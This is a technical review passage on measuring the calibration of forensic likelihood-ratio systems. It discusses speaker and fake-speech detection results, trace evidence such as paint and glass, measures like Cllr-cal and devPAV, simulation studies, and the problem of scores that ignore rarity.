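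Other recent evaluations do not measure calibration. The *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2026), for a contest on speakers who switch languages, ranks systems by equal error rate and breaks ties by minimum detection cost. *OpenSVBench* (2026), a benchmark from October 2026 that covers 11 groups of scenarios, uses the same two measures. Both measures use a threshold chosen after the scores are known, so a team could square all its LRs or multiply them by 1,000 without changing its rank. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the most informative way of representing a voice, since others can calibrate the scores later. But a high rank is no reason to trust the size of a system's LRs. Some individual studies also report measures that depend on calibration. *AMECxSV* (2026), on speaker verification across languages, gives the equal error rate, Cllr and the actual detection cost at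 priors of 0.01 and 0.001, with confidence intervals from 1,000 random resamplings of the comparisons.

In the related field of fake-speech detection, where H1 is that a recording is genuine, calibration has only recently become a concern. The organisers of a 2024 challenge wrote in *ASVspoof 5* (2024) that the results revealed a "hitherto ignored issue of score calibration". *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) reports that the challenge considered Cllr alongside minimum detection cost and equal error rate. *WeDefense* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for the task, shows how large the problem can be. It converts the outputs of two neural networks into LRs and tests them on the challenge's evaluation data, before and after calibration by logistic regression on a separate development set.

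| Network | Cllr before | Cllr after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5.919 | 0.914 |
| SSL-MHFA | 1.279 | 0.564 |

Before calibration, a user with even prior odds would have done better to ignore either network's output. Logistic regression keeps the outputs in the same order, as long as higher scores still mean stronger support for H1, so Cllr-min is the same before and after. The whole improvement therefore comes from better calibration. Miscalibration accounted for at least 5.0 of the first network's original Cllr of 5.9 and at least 0.7 of the second's 1.3.

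After calibration, the second network had a Cllr of 0.076 on the development set and 0.564 on the evaluation data. Some of this gap is expected, because the transform was fitted to the development set and the evaluation data contain a wider range of faking methods. Without Cllr-min, one cannot tell how much of the 0.564 is due to fakes that the network fails to recognise and how much to a transform that no longer fits.

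## Paint, glass, ink and fingerprints: finding where the evidence is overstated

A high Cllr-cal shows that a system's LRs are miscalibrated, but not which ones. A forensic scientist who obtains an LR of 12,000 for two flakes of car paint needs to know whether LRs of that size are too high, and by how much. Finding out requires examining parts of the scale, and possibly priors, separately instead of averaging over everything.

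### Tippett plots

The oldest tool for this is the Tippett plot, named after C. F. Tippett, whose team compared flakes of paint in 1968. It has two falling curves, one for comparisons where H1 is true and one for comparisons where H2 is true. Each curve shows the percentage of those comparisons with an LR above the value on the horizontal axis. At an LR of 1, the height of the H2 curve is the rate of misleading evidence when H2 is true, and 100% minus the height of the H1 curve is the rate when H1 is true.

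*Information-theoretical assessment of the performance of likelihood ratio computation methods* (Ramos, Gonzalez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) lists several weaknesses of the plot. If one method misleads less often when H1 is true and another misleads less often when H2 is true, the plot doesn't show which is better. It doesn't penalize a misleading LR of 1,000 more than a misleading LR of 2. Two systems with identical discrimination can also have very different plots, because rescaling the LRs moves both curves.

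Miscalibration is visible in a Tippett plot, but only faintly. In a calibrated system, every output above r is more than r times as common under H1 as under H2. At an LR of 100, the H2 curve must therefore be less than a hundredth as high as the H1 curve, which puts it below 1%. On an axis from 0 to 100%, a reader can hardly tell a curve at 0.5% from one at 3%, although in a large test 3% would be clear evidence of miscalibration.

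### Empirical cross-entropy at every prior

Ramos and Gonzalez-Rodriguez (2007), in *Information-Theoretical Evaluation of Likelihood Ratios*, proposed a measure based on cross-entropy for any forensic field that reports LRs. It is the logarithmic penalty behind Cllr, but calculated for any prior odds O instead of even odds only:

empirical cross-entropy = (P(H1)/N₁) Σ log₂(1 + 1/(r × O)) + (P(H2)/N₂) Σ log₂(1 + r × O).

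The sums, N₁ and N₂ are the same as in the formula for Cllr, and P(H1) and P(H2) are the prior probabilities. When the prior odds are even, both probabilities are ½ and the formula gives Cllr. The result is again in bits.

Since the forensic scientist doesn't know the court's prior odds, the plot shows the measure for a range of them. Its three curves are for the system's LRs, the same LRs after PAV, and a neutral system that always reports an LR of 1. The eight comparisons from the section on speaker recognition give the following values at three priors.

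| Prior odds | System | After PAV | Always LR = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.355 | 0.177 | 0.439 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.690 | 0.344 | 1.000 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.274 | 0.132 | 0.439 |

The gap between the first two curves shows the loss from miscalibration, as Cllr-cal does at even odds. Ramos, Franco-Pedroso and colleagues (2018), in *Deconstructing Cross-Entropy for Probabilistic Binary Classifiers*, used the gap to check a calibration transform. They fitted the transform to speaker comparisons from NIST's 2008 evaluation and tested it on 3,704 same-speaker and 233,077 different-speaker comparisons from 2010. The transform lowered the system's curve sharply at all the priors they plotted, but the curve stayed above the PAV curve. They attribute the remaining gap to differences between the 2008 and 2010 data.

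Wherever a system's curve is above the neutral curve, a user with those prior odds would do better to ignore the LRs. Ramos and colleagues illustrated this in a 2013 paper with glass from 87 car windows and 78 building windows, which gave 165 same-source and 13,530 different-source comparisons. They tried three statistical models, one using only sodium, silicon and calcium and the other two using seven elements. The seven-element models discriminated better, as their lower PAV curves showed, but their calibration was so poor that the three-element model did best overall. Even that model was worse than using no LRs once the prior odds exceeded about 4 to 1. For the other two, the limits were about 2 to 1 and even odds.

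A few comparisons caused much of the poor performance. The three-element model gave two samples of the same window an LR of 10⁻¹², the lowest value the researchers allowed. At prior odds of 100 to 1, this one pair adds 0.20 bits to the average information shortfall, while a user who ignored the evidence altogether would be only 0.08 bits short. Ramos and colleagues plot each comparison's contribution separately, so a laboratory can find such pairs and investigate them.

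In this example the problem appeared at high prior odds, where same-source pairs with tiny LRs have the most weight. Different-source pairs with huge LRs have the most weight at low prior odds, where two models for another glass collection, of 62 objects, did worse than neutral in the 2018 paper. An empirical cross-entropy plot can therefore give a hint of an error's direction. But its horizontal axis shows prior odds, not LRs, so a scientist cannot use it to check whether a particular LR, such as 12,000, is miscalibrated. Like Cllr, it also does not account for sampling variability.

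Empirical cross-entropy is easy to confuse with expected calibration error, a machine-learning measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, because both are abbreviated ECE. The documentation for the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *lir.plotting.expected_calibration_error* module, for example, describes a function that computes empirical cross-entropy.

### Testing one range of LRs at a time

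To avoid estimating densities at single LRs, Hannig and Iyer add up the calibration condition g(r) = r f(r) over an interval. If a system is calibrated, then for any a and b,

share of H1-true outputs between a and b = ∫ₐᵇ r f(r) dr.

The left-hand side, L, is a simple count. To work out the right-hand side, R, they integrate by parts, which replaces the density f with S(r), the share of H2-true outputs above r:

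R = a S(a) − b S(b) + ∫ₐᵇ S(r) dr.

For a given set of comparisons this amounts to something simple. Take the H2-true comparisons with an LR between a and b, add up their LRs, and divide by the total number of H2-true comparisons. The calibration discrepancy for the interval is then

d = log₁₀ L − log₁₀ R.

Suppose 5 of 1,000 different-source comparisons have LRs between 10 and 100: 12, 15, 20, 30 and 43. Their sum is 120, and dividing by 1,000 gives an R of 0.12. If the system is calibrated, about 12% of same-source comparisons should fall in this interval, or 24 out of 200. If only 6 of the 200 do, L is 0.03 and d is log₁₀(0.03/0.12), or −0.6. The LRs in this interval are on average four times too high.

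Hannig and Iyer call LRs overstated when they are too high (negative d) and understated when they are too low (positive d). Both terms refer to support for H1, so an LR of 1/50 that should be 1/500 is overstated, even though it understates the evidence for different sources.

The discrepancy, d, distinguishes errors that Cllr-cal cannot. Multiplying a calibrated system's LRs by 100 makes d −2 everywhere. Squaring them makes d positive below an LR of 1 and negative above it. But d is an average over an interval, so errors can cancel out if LRs are too high near 10 and too low near 100.

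### Confidence bands from random numbers

Another sample of paint or glass would give a different d. To measure this uncertainty, Hannig and Iyer use generalized fiducial inference, which grew out of an idea the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1935. In *Are reported likelihood ratios well calibrated?*, a short 2019 paper with the first version of the test, Hannig, Riman and colleagues write that Fisher's idea was unpopular for most of the 20th century.

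The method relies on a fact that holds for any system with continuous outputs. For each H1-true output in the sample, some share of all the H1-true outputs the system could produce lies above it, and these shares behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Nobody knows the shares, but a computer can generate plausible ones. Klomp's *Consistency Metrics for LR-Systems* (2024) describes the steps. The computer sorts the outputs, draws as many random numbers as there are outputs, and matches the smallest number to the highest output, the next smallest to the next highest, and so on. Joining the points gives one curve that could have produced the data.

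With 40 outputs, for example, the share above the highest one is the smallest of 40 random numbers. Half the time it is below 2%, but one time in 20 it exceeds 7%. The method therefore allows for the system often producing LRs higher than any in the sample.

The computer does the same for the H2-true outputs and calculates d for every interval from the two curves. Repeating the whole procedure many times (Klomp uses 100 repetitions) gives a spread of values of d for each interval. The median is the estimate, and the middle 95% is the pointwise confidence interval. The simultaneous band is wider because it has to contain 95% of the simulated results across all intervals at once.

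Hannig and Iyer recommend the pointwise interval for judging a single reported LR and the simultaneous band for judging a whole system. By default, they divide the LR scale at powers of ten, which gives nine ranges in the paint example. If a system is perfectly calibrated and the nine results are independent, there is a 37% chance that at least one pointwise interval excludes zero, so a few small violations are weak evidence of miscalibration.

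They also prove that both kinds of band have the right coverage in large samples if the outputs are independent. In studies of trace materials they usually aren't, because these studies compare every object with every other. With 40 objects, each one appears in 39 different-source comparisons, and a single unusual object can distort all 39. The bands in such studies are therefore probably too narrow.

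### Four kinds of evidence

Hannig and Iyer applied the test to four published sets of comparisons. The paint, glass and ink data come from a 2013 textbook by Grzegorz Zadora and colleagues, and the fingerprint data from a 2012 study by Cedric Neumann and colleagues. All four systems discriminate well, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.94. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen same-source LR is higher than a randomly chosen different-source one.

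The textbook's researchers took paint from 36 cars, divided each sample into three portions and measured eight organic compounds in each portion. They divided seven of the measurements by the eighth, calculated an LR for each ratio, and multiplied the seven LRs together. The area under the ROC curve is 0.982, but the calibration is very poor. When the system reports an LR of 12,000, the 95% pointwise interval for d runs from about −5 to −3, so the reported LR is 1,000 to 100,000 times too high and should be between 0.12 and 12. Someone with prior odds of 1 to 100 who trusts the reported LR ends up with odds of 120 to 1 that the paint came from the same car, when the odds should be no better than about 1 to 8.

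Elsewhere in the paper, Hannig and Iyer say that LRs between 10,000 and 100,000 are overstated by a factor of at least 100, presumably because they are using the wider simultaneous band. Even by that estimate, the stated LR of 12,000 corresponds to an actual LR of at most 120.

Multiplying the LRs is a likely cause of the overstatement, though Hannig and Iyer do not test this. Multiplication is correct only if the measurements are independent under each hypothesis. If seven measurements all reflect the same feature of the paint and each has an LR of 10, the product is ten million, but the actual LR is still 10. Such a product can rank the pairs well while greatly exaggerating the strength of the evidence.

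**Glass.** This collection is larger, with 12 fragments from each of 200 objects. The system compares seven elements, each relative to oxygen, and the area under its ROC curve is 0.958. Its LRs are too low below 10 and too high between 10 and 1,000. The system therefore exaggerates the evidence in both directions, much as squaring the LRs would, except that its LRs between 1 and 10 are too cautious. The empirical cross-entropy plot shows a smaller gap due to miscalibration than for paint, but doesn't show that the error changes direction at 10.

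There are too few LRs above 1,000 for the test. This is unfortunate because a few different-source pairs received very high LRs, which would be the most dangerous errors in casework.

**Ink.** The textbook's researchers measured the colour of 40 inks ten times each and made 40 same-source and 780 different-source comparisons. The area under the ROC curve is 0.94, the lowest of the four, but the calibration is the best. The confidence band includes zero or only just misses it over the whole range, and the system's empirical cross-entropy is close to the curve after PAV.

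That is weaker support for the system than it may seem, because 40 same-source comparisons are too few to reveal moderate errors. If 4 of the 40 fall in a given interval, the observed share is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 3% to 24%. An LR twice as high as it should be would easily go unnoticed.

Neumann and colleagues' fingerprint system compares a mark from a crime scene with a reference print, using between 3 and 12 minutiae (points where a ridge ends or splits). The area under the ROC curve is 0.996 with three minutiae and 1.000 with 11. But when Hannig and Iyer pooled all the comparisons, they found that the system overstates LRs from 1/100 to 10,000, so the error favours the hypothesis that the suspect left the mark both below and above an LR of 1. Between 10,000 and 100,000, the confidence interval is too wide to draw a conclusion.

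A calibration transform could correct the pooled LRs without changing their order, and Morrison had already tried one on these data in 2013. But pooling averages the discrepancy over marks with few and many minutiae, and the two groups may need different corrections. A system can be calibrated on the pooled data and still overstate the evidence from three-point marks, as long as it understates the evidence from others.

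### A simulation with known distributions

With real evidence nobody knows the actual LRs, so Hannig and Iyer also tested the method on simulated data. A single measurement x follows a gamma distribution with shape 10 and scale 2 when H1 is true, and with shape 1 and scale 2 when H2 is true. The averages are 20 and 2. Dividing the two densities gives the true LR,

LR = (x/2)⁹/9!,

which is about 2,760 when x is 20.

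A forensic scientist wouldn't know these distributions and would have to choose a model. To imitate this, Hannig and Iyer fitted normal distributions to the logarithm of x and used them to calculate a second set of LRs. They did this with small data sets (100 H1-true and 5,000 H2-true measurements) and large ones (100,000 of each). The table shows how often the simultaneous band included zero, meaning that the test found no miscalibration.

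| LRs calculated from | Small data sets | Large data sets |
|---|---|---|
| True gamma distributions | 96% | 95% |
| Fitted normal distributions | 26% | 0% |

The first row is as expected for a 95% band. In the second, the test detects the wrong model in about three quarters of the small data sets and all the large ones. Most detections in the small data sets come from LRs between 1 and 10. For LRs between 1/10 and 1, the pointwise interval misses the error 91% of the time.

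The fitted model understates the evidence by a factor of two to three in the large data sets. The small data set gave nearly the same estimates, with wider bands. More data did not improve the model's calibration, because the logarithm of a gamma variable is not normal.

Hannig and Iyer consider an error of this size to be of little practical concern, but the intervals they report for the fitted model cover only LRs up to 10. The two fitted normal curves cannot produce an LR above about 53, and roughly 90% of the H1-true outputs lie between 10 and that limit. Compared with LRs calculated directly from the gamma distributions, the outputs in this range are about 20 times too low on average. Such an error barely shows on the empirical cross-entropy plot. When H1 is true and the prior odds are even, reporting an LR of 50 instead of 1,000 raises the logarithmic penalty by less than 0.03 bits.

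### Ranges with outputs from only one hypothesis

The interval from 10 to 100 is missing from those results probably because of how the method treats the edges of the data. The proof that the bands are valid requires outputs from both hypotheses above the last interval, but the fitted model never produces an LR above 100.

For most real systems, the limit comes from the different-source (H2-true) comparisons. An actual LR is a ratio of two frequencies, and if none of these comparisons produced an output in some range, the data give no estimate of the denominator there. The actual LR could be 1,000 or a billion. Any estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly H2-true outputs become rarer, which the comparisons cannot confirm. Hannig and colleagues made such an assumption in 2019 by extending the H2-true outputs of two DNA programs with a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard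 model for the tails of distributions. The 2021 version of the test instead gives no estimate for such a range.

This problem is worst for good systems, because the better a system separates the hypotheses, the less its outputs under H1 and H2 overlap. In the gamma simulation, about a fifth of the true LRs under H1 are between 10,000 and 100,000. But it seems only about two of the small data sets had enough H2-true outputs for Hannig and Iyer to test that interval.

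Enlarging the collection improves tests of very large LRs only slowly. In a calibrated system, at most one H2-true comparison in a million can have an LR of a million or more. The 200 glass objects can form 19,900 different-source pairs. A laboratory would need more than 1,400 objects to form a million pairs, and it should still expect at most one such LR among them.

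## Simulated systems: testing the calibration measures themselves

If Cllr-cal is 0.05 for a collection of glass fragments, the system may be miscalibrated, or the collection may be too small for the measure to work properly. Only a simulation can show which explanation is right, because researchers know in advance whether the simulated LRs are calibrated and can check the measure's result against that.

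### Differentiation and stability

In *Measuring calibration of likelihood-ratio systems*, Vergeer, van Schaik and Sjerps tested four measures this way. They drew log-LRs from calibrated Gaussian pairs with s² between 2 and 34, giving equal error rates from 24% for the weakest system to 0.18% for the strongest. Each simulated data set had between 50 and 300 H1-true cases.

They then distorted the LRs in the same four ways as the Netherlands Forensic Institute's demonstration, making every LR too large, too small, too extreme or too weak. In a second experiment, they kept the calibrated LRs unchanged and added one grossly misleading LR, because forensic data sets often contain a few.

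They judged the measures by two criteria, differentiation and stability. Differentiation means a measure gives clearly different values for calibrated and miscalibrated systems. Stability means it gives about the same value for every calibrated system, however well the system discriminates and however many cases there are. A laboratory needs stability to tell whether a value such as 0.05 is high for a calibrated system.

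Two of the measures failed in many of the simulated conditions. One uses the average LR and is discussed again in connection with DNA software. The other, following the statistician Richard Royall, counts misleading LRs stronger than 2, meaning those above 2 when H2 is true or below 1/2 when H1 is true. This count can differ widely between perfectly calibrated systems. In a calculation with Gaussian pairs, 12% of the H2-true LRs exceed 2 in the weakest simulated system and 0.1% in the strongest, although both are perfectly calibrated. The count also changes little when LRs are exaggerated. With s² = 12, squaring every LR raises the share of H2-true LRs above 2 only from 2.7% to 3.3%.

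The other two measures were Cllr-cal and a new one, devPAV, which the three researchers designed themselves.

### How to compute devPAV

devPAV is the average distance between the stated LRs and the LRs after PAV, in powers of ten. The calculation has four steps.

1. Apply PAV to the validation data and convert each pool's probability to an LR.
2. Plot the base-10 logarithm of the LR after PAV against that of the stated LR, and join the points. Leave out points where PAV gives 0 or infinity, so that the curve runs from the smallest H1-true LR to the largest H2-true LR.
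3. Add up the area between this curve and the diagonal, on which the two LRs are equal.
4. Divide the area by the length of the curve's range on the horizontal axis.

In the eight-comparison example from the section on speaker recognition, PAV turned the outputs 0.5, 5 and 8 into an LR of 2 and the other five outputs into 0 or infinity. The curve is therefore a flat line at log₁₀ 2 = 0.30, running from log₁₀ 0.5 = −0.30 to log₁₀ 8 = 0.90. It crosses the diagonal at its midpoint, forming two equal triangles with a total area of 0.36. Dividing by the length of 1.20 gives a devPAV of 0.30, so the stated LRs in this range are off by a factor of 2 on average. The other five comparisons affect the result only through their effect on PAV.

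Cllr-cal and devPAV weight errors very differently. Suppose the weakest and strongest simulated systems both produce LRs that are ten times too high. With unlimited data, devPAV would be 1 for both, because every stated LR is one power of ten away from the actual one. Cllr-cal would be 0.58 for the weakest system and 0.006 for the strongest, because most of the strongest system's LRs are so far from 1 that a factor of ten hardly changes the penalty.

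In the simulations, devPAV performed as well as Cllr-cal or clearly better under almost all conditions. Vergeer, van Schaik and Sjerps recommend using both measures but prefer devPAV. They also recommend repeating the comparison with non-normal distributions.

### PAV mistakes chance for miscalibration

Even a perfectly calibrated system almost never has the ideal Cllr-cal of 0 on a finite set of comparisons. Cllr-min cannot be higher than Cllr, because leaving the LRs unchanged is one of the maps available to PAV. PAV also fits chance patterns in the data, which lowers Cllr-min, and Cllr-cal, the difference between Cllr and Cllr-min, includes that reduction as if it were miscalibration.

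As an extreme case, suppose a system has learned practically nothing and gives every pair an LR between 0.99 and 1.01. It is calibrated, and its Cllr is 1. A laboratory tests it on two same-source pairs (S) and two different-source pairs (D), then ranks the four by LR. Because the LRs carry almost no information, the six possible orders of S and D are about equally likely.

| Order, lowest LR first | Cllr-min | Cllr-cal |
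|---|---|---|
| D D S S | 0 | 1 |
| D S D S | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D S S D | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| S D D S | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| S D S D | 1 | 0 |
| S S D D | 1 | 0 |

Cllr-cal averages 0.35, although the correct value is 0. One time in six it is 1, and the laboratory would conclude that its system discriminates perfectly but needs a better transform.

Morrison raised this objection to both Cllr-cal and devPAV within months of devPAV's publication. He argued that PAV overfits because evaluators fit and score it on the same validation data, and because the fitted curve can take any shape that keeps the outputs in order.

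Morrison demonstrated the effect with the normally distributed scores from his scales example. In each run, he drew 50 same-source and 1,225 different-source scores as calibration data, and the same numbers of each as validation data. He fitted a straight-line transform to the first set, applied it to the second and computed Cllr. Because he knew the distributions, he could compare this Cllr with its expected value for perfectly calibrated LRs, which is 0.240. He calls the difference the perfect metric of calibration, though nobody can calculate it outside simulations.

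Over 10,000 runs, Cllr scattered around 0.240 with a slight tendency to be higher. Cllr-min was mostly well below 0.240. Cllr-cal therefore made the systems look worse calibrated than they were. On average, the straight-line transform gave LRs closer to the true ones than PAV did, although the LRs after PAV are supposed to be the ideal.

Morrison also replaced PAV with a second straight-line fit to the validation data. With linear discriminant analysis, which fits two normal curves of equal variance, the difference between Cllr before and after this second fit was nearly symmetrical around 0. With logistic regression, it tended only slightly towards positive values. Most of the excess in Cllr-cal therefore comes from PAV's flexibility.

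However, a straight-line fit cannot fully replace PAV. In another set of runs, Morrison gave the same-source scores a long lower tail. The straight-line transform no longer suited the data, and Cllr was usually above its expected value, now 0.461, so the systems really were miscalibrated. The second straight-line fit did not reveal this, because it cannot correct the errors of the first when the right transform is a curve. PAV can fit a curve, but its flexibility also makes it prone to fitting noise.

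Morrison also repeated part of the earlier study, with s² of 2, 12, 22 and 34 and with 50, 100 or 300 same-source scores. Every system was perfectly calibrated, so a stable measure should have had the same median throughout. The median varied 27-fold for Cllr-cal and 5-fold for devPAV. Cllr-cal fell as the systems discriminated better and as the data sets grew. devPAV rose with better discrimination, and Morrison suspects this is because the range over which one can calculate it shrinks. With s² = 34, half of the H1-true LRs are above 24 million, and only about 40% of data sets with 300 H1-true cases contain any below 1. Morrison concedes that including such an extreme system may make the test somewhat unfair.

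His claim has limits that are easy to overlook. It concerns systems to which somebody has already fitted a suitable transform with few parameters, and it concerns casework, where relevant data are usually scarce. He does not extend it to uncalibrated systems, to research and development, or to the choice between several systems. (He also holds that courts need no measure of calibration at all, a view that belongs with the voice recordings in a later section.)

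So a positive Cllr-cal is not by itself evidence of miscalibration, and its size matters. Overfitting cannot explain the 5 bits that logistic regression removed from one of the fake-speech detectors. But it may well explain most of the 0.022 in the Netherlands Forensic Institute's demonstration, where the transform was of the right kind and the test had only 1,000 scores.

### Calibrated systems with realistic shapes

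Morrison and the designers of devPAV worked mostly with normal distributions. To test how the measures perform on LRs distributed like those from real evidence, Klomp started from seven forensic data sets. Five contained comparisons of firearm marks on cartridge cases, one of gunshot residue and one of petrol.

For each data set, Klomp kept only the H2-true LRs and smoothed their distribution f. The calibration condition g(r) = r f(r) then gives g, the H1-true distribution that a calibrated system would need. At first g is usually not a proper distribution, because the areas under the two curves differ. Klomp stretched or squeezed the H2-true curve in small steps until the areas matched. LRs drawn from the two curves come from a system that is calibrated by construction and roughly as irregular as the original.

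Klomp applied the four distortions to these systems, each at two strengths, and added a normal system for comparison. Each condition had 1,000 simulated data sets, with three H2-true LRs for every H1-true one. To measure differentiation, Klomp calculated how much the middle 90% of a measure's values for the calibrated system overlapped with the middle 90% for each distorted system. The table gives the average overlap, where 0% means complete separation.

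| H1-true cases | Overlap with Cllr-cal | Overlap with devPAV |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 29% |
| 150 | 3% | 13% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 4% |

Cllr-cal did better than devPAV at every size. It did better even on the normal system, where its overlap at 150 cases was 10%, against 18% for devPAV. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier preference for devPAV. Klomp used a version of devPAV that smooths the steps in the PAV curve, but the original version had almost the same overlap on normal data.

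Much of devPAV's weaker performance comes from data with a few extreme LRs. Klomp included one collection of cartridge cases twice, with and without a cap on very large and very small LRs. At 150 cases, devPAV's overlap was 4% with the cap and 25% without it, compared with 1% and 2% for Cllr-cal. This is probably because devPAV gives equal lengths of the logarithmic scale equal weight, so a long stretch with very few comparisons can dominate the average.

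The ranking reversed for stability. Klomp measured how much the values that each measure gave to calibrated data sets of different sizes overlapped, with a higher overlap meaning a more stable measure. The overlap was 92% for devPAV and 25% for Cllr-cal. The advantage was much smaller when Klomp held the size fixed and compared calibrated systems built from different kinds of evidence. With 50 H1-true cases, the overlap was 78% for devPAV and 60% for Cllr-cal, but with 300 it was 54% and 55%. devPAV's advantage in stability is therefore mainly that it depends less on the amount of data.

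Klomp also tested the average size of the estimated discrepancy across intervals, a measure derived from Hannig and Iyer's confidence bands. It performed about as well as devPAV on the larger data sets but often gave no result with 50 H1-true cases.

### Comparing with a calibrated system on the same data

A laboratory would not need a measure with the same reference value everywhere if it could work out what a calibrated system would show on its own data set. Jochen Bröcker and Leonard Smith proposed a way to do this for weather forecasts, which they called consistency resampling. It keeps the forecasts but replaces the real weather with weather simulated from the forecast probabilities. On a day with a 70% forecast of rain, the simulation produces rain with a probability of 70%. The forecasts are then calibrated by construction, so any gap between the forecast probabilities and the simulated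 frequency of rain is noise.

The same idea carries over to LRs. Suppose the validation data contain N₁ H1-true and N₂ H2-true comparisons. If the system is calibrated, a comparison with output r has a probability of

p = r N₁/(N₂ + r N₁)

of being H1-true. With 50 same-source and 1,225 different-source pairs, for example, an output of 10 gives 500/1,725, or 0.29. The computer draws a new label for every output with this probability and calculates Cllr-cal or devPAV from the new labels. After 1,000 repetitions (ideally also drawing a fresh sample of the outputs each time) the laboratory has the range of values that a calibrated system would produce with outputs like these. If the observed value is higher than 95% of them, noise and overfitting are an unlikely explanation.

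This answers most of Morrison's objection, because PAV overfits the simulated labels just as it overfits the real ones. In the example with four comparisons, it would have shown that even a Cllr-cal of 1 is not unusual. But a value inside the range only weakly supports the system. When the outputs come from only one hypothesis, we can learn as little about the actual LRs from the simulated labels as from the real ones.

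Klomp's construction can serve the same purpose. It produces whole new data sets with the right shape and size, but it requires a smoothing step that consistency resampling does not.

### 1,225 pairs from 50 sources

Drawing the labels one by one treats the comparisons as independent, which they rarely are. The 1,225 different-source scores in Morrison's simulation represent all possible pairs of 50 sources (50 × 49/2). In a real collection these pairs would share sources, as the pairs of trace materials do, but Morrison leaves out this dependence for simplicity. Vergeer also warns that scores from reused measurements are not independent.

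The effect on precision can be large. Let n be the number of sources and M = n(n − 1)/2 the number of pairs. Each pair shares a source with 2(n − 2) others. If the penalties of two pairs that share a source have a correlation of ρ, and those of pairs with no source in common are uncorrelated, the variance of the average penalty is

(σ²/M) × [1 + 2(n − 2)ρ],

where σ² is the variance of a single penalty. For independent pairs the bracket is 1. With 50 sources and a correlation of only 0.1 it is 10.6, so the 1,225 pairs are worth about 116 independent ones. In the worst case, a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 25, which is also the number of pairs one gets by using each source only once.

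The remedy is to resample sources instead of comparisons. The computer draws 50 sources at random from the 50 in the collection, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the measure from all the comparisons between the drawn sources, except those between a source and its own copy. The spread over many repetitions shows how much the result depends on which sources happened to be in the collection. Resampling the comparisons ignores the dependence between them and gives intervals that are too narrow.

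This works reasonably well for Cllr. It needs care for Cllr-cal and devPAV, because repeated sources produce repeated outputs, which PAV can fit even more closely than the original data. A laboratory also cannot simply combine the method with consistency resampling, because labels drawn separately for each pair can contradict each other. For example, they could assign recordings A and B to the same speaker, and B and C to the same speaker, but A and C to different speakers. To allow for both problems, a laboratory has to simulate whole sources, including several measurements of each, and run the complete system on them. That requires a model of the measurements, and a poor model would undermine the comparison.

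### Scores that ignore rarity

A system can pass all of these tests and still give an LR that differs from the one the full measurements support. Many systems reduce two sets of measurements to a score and then calculate the LR of that score. If the score measures only how similar the two items are, it leaves out how common their shared features are. Two unusually high-pitched voices then get the same LR as two equally similar voices of average pitch, although a match on a rare feature is stronger evidence.

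Morrison and Enzinger (2018), in *Score based procedures for the calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, argue that scores must take account of both similarity and typicality. Morrison (2015) had presented simulations in support of this view in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*. Each simulated source has its own average for one measured quantity. These averages follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and repeated measurements of a source vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1. Across the population, measurements near 0 are common and measurements near 4 are rare.

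Let x be the measurement of the trace and d its distance from the suspect's average, which is known. Dividing the density of x for the suspect by its density in the population gives

LR = √5 × exp(x²/10 − d²/2).

The term x²/10 rewards rarity. A system that sees only d has to compare the distribution of differences within sources (standard deviation 1) with the distribution between sources (standard deviation 3), which gives

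LR = 3 × exp(−4d²/9).

For a suspect with an average of 2, the two formulas give the following LRs.

| Trace | LR from the full measurements | LR from the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (common) | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 4 (rare) | 1.5 | 0.51 |

The system that uses only the difference is too favourable to H1 for the common trace, and for the rare trace it supports H2 when the evidence supports H1. Yet it is perfectly calibrated. Its LR of 0.51 for a difference of 2 is exactly the frequency of that difference among H1-true pairs divided by its frequency among H2-true pairs. In general, the LR of a score equals the average of the full LRs over all H2-true pairs with that score, so the errors for common and rare traces cancel out. Cllr-cal, devPAV and the interval test all group cases by the system's output, so none of them can detect these errors.

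Morrison used 100 simulated samples of 100 sources each to measure how far the LRs from various methods were from the true ones. The typical error was a factor of 1.1 when he modelled the measurements directly and about 1.6 when he used scores based on difference or similarity alone. Scores that also accounted for typicality (how common or rare the measurements are) gave errors between 1.2 and 3.6, so including it helped only with a suitable method of converting scores to LRs. The best results came from smoothed density curves and logistic regression, and the worst from two normal curves with unequal variances, which fitted the scores badly.

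Morrison argues that the full measurements should set the benchmark, because the score is derived from them and contains less information than they do. He rejects the possible defence that the score is a different piece of evidence, in the way that an object's width is different evidence from its length.

Vergeer disagrees that there is a benchmark, arguing that no LR is the true one because the value always depends on the data, the model and the choice of what to count as evidence. One can still compare how well different systems perform over many cases, and Vergeer does this with strictly proper scoring rules.

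The argument relies only on the definition of such a rule. For any set of full measurements, the posterior probability based on all of them is the true probability of H1 given that evidence, so stating it gives the lowest expected penalty. Averaged over all cases, a calibrated system that uses the full measurements is therefore at least as good as a calibrated system that uses a score derived from them. Similarly, among cases with a given score, the probability based on that score is the true one, so stating the prior instead cannot give a lower expected penalty. Using even a score that ignores rarity is therefore at least as good on average as leaving the evidence out.

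In Morrison's example the loss is modest. Cllr is 0.70 with the full measurements, 0.73 with the difference alone and 1 without evidence, so the difference provides about 90% of the benefit. With other evidence, the loss from ignoring rarity can be far larger. Suppose half the population has one type of a genetic marker and 1% has each of 50 other types. A system that registers only whether two samples match gives every match an LR of 3.9, but the LR should be 2 for the common type and 100 for a rare one.

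Vergeer's proof assumes that both systems are calibrated, but in practice score-based systems often meet this condition more easily. Modelling many measurements at once requires a lot of data, whereas a score is a single number whose distribution is easier to estimate. When the condition fails, using more measurements can make a system worse overall, as happened with the seven-element glass models.

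An average over cases does not help a suspect whose LR is too high because their features are common. Vergeer accepts that this bias exists but replies that every system has some bias. Choosing which elements or which parts of a fingerprint to measure also puts certain suspects at a disadvantage, and in that case it may be impossible to tell which ones. An expert who can see that a suspect's features are common can adjust the LR.

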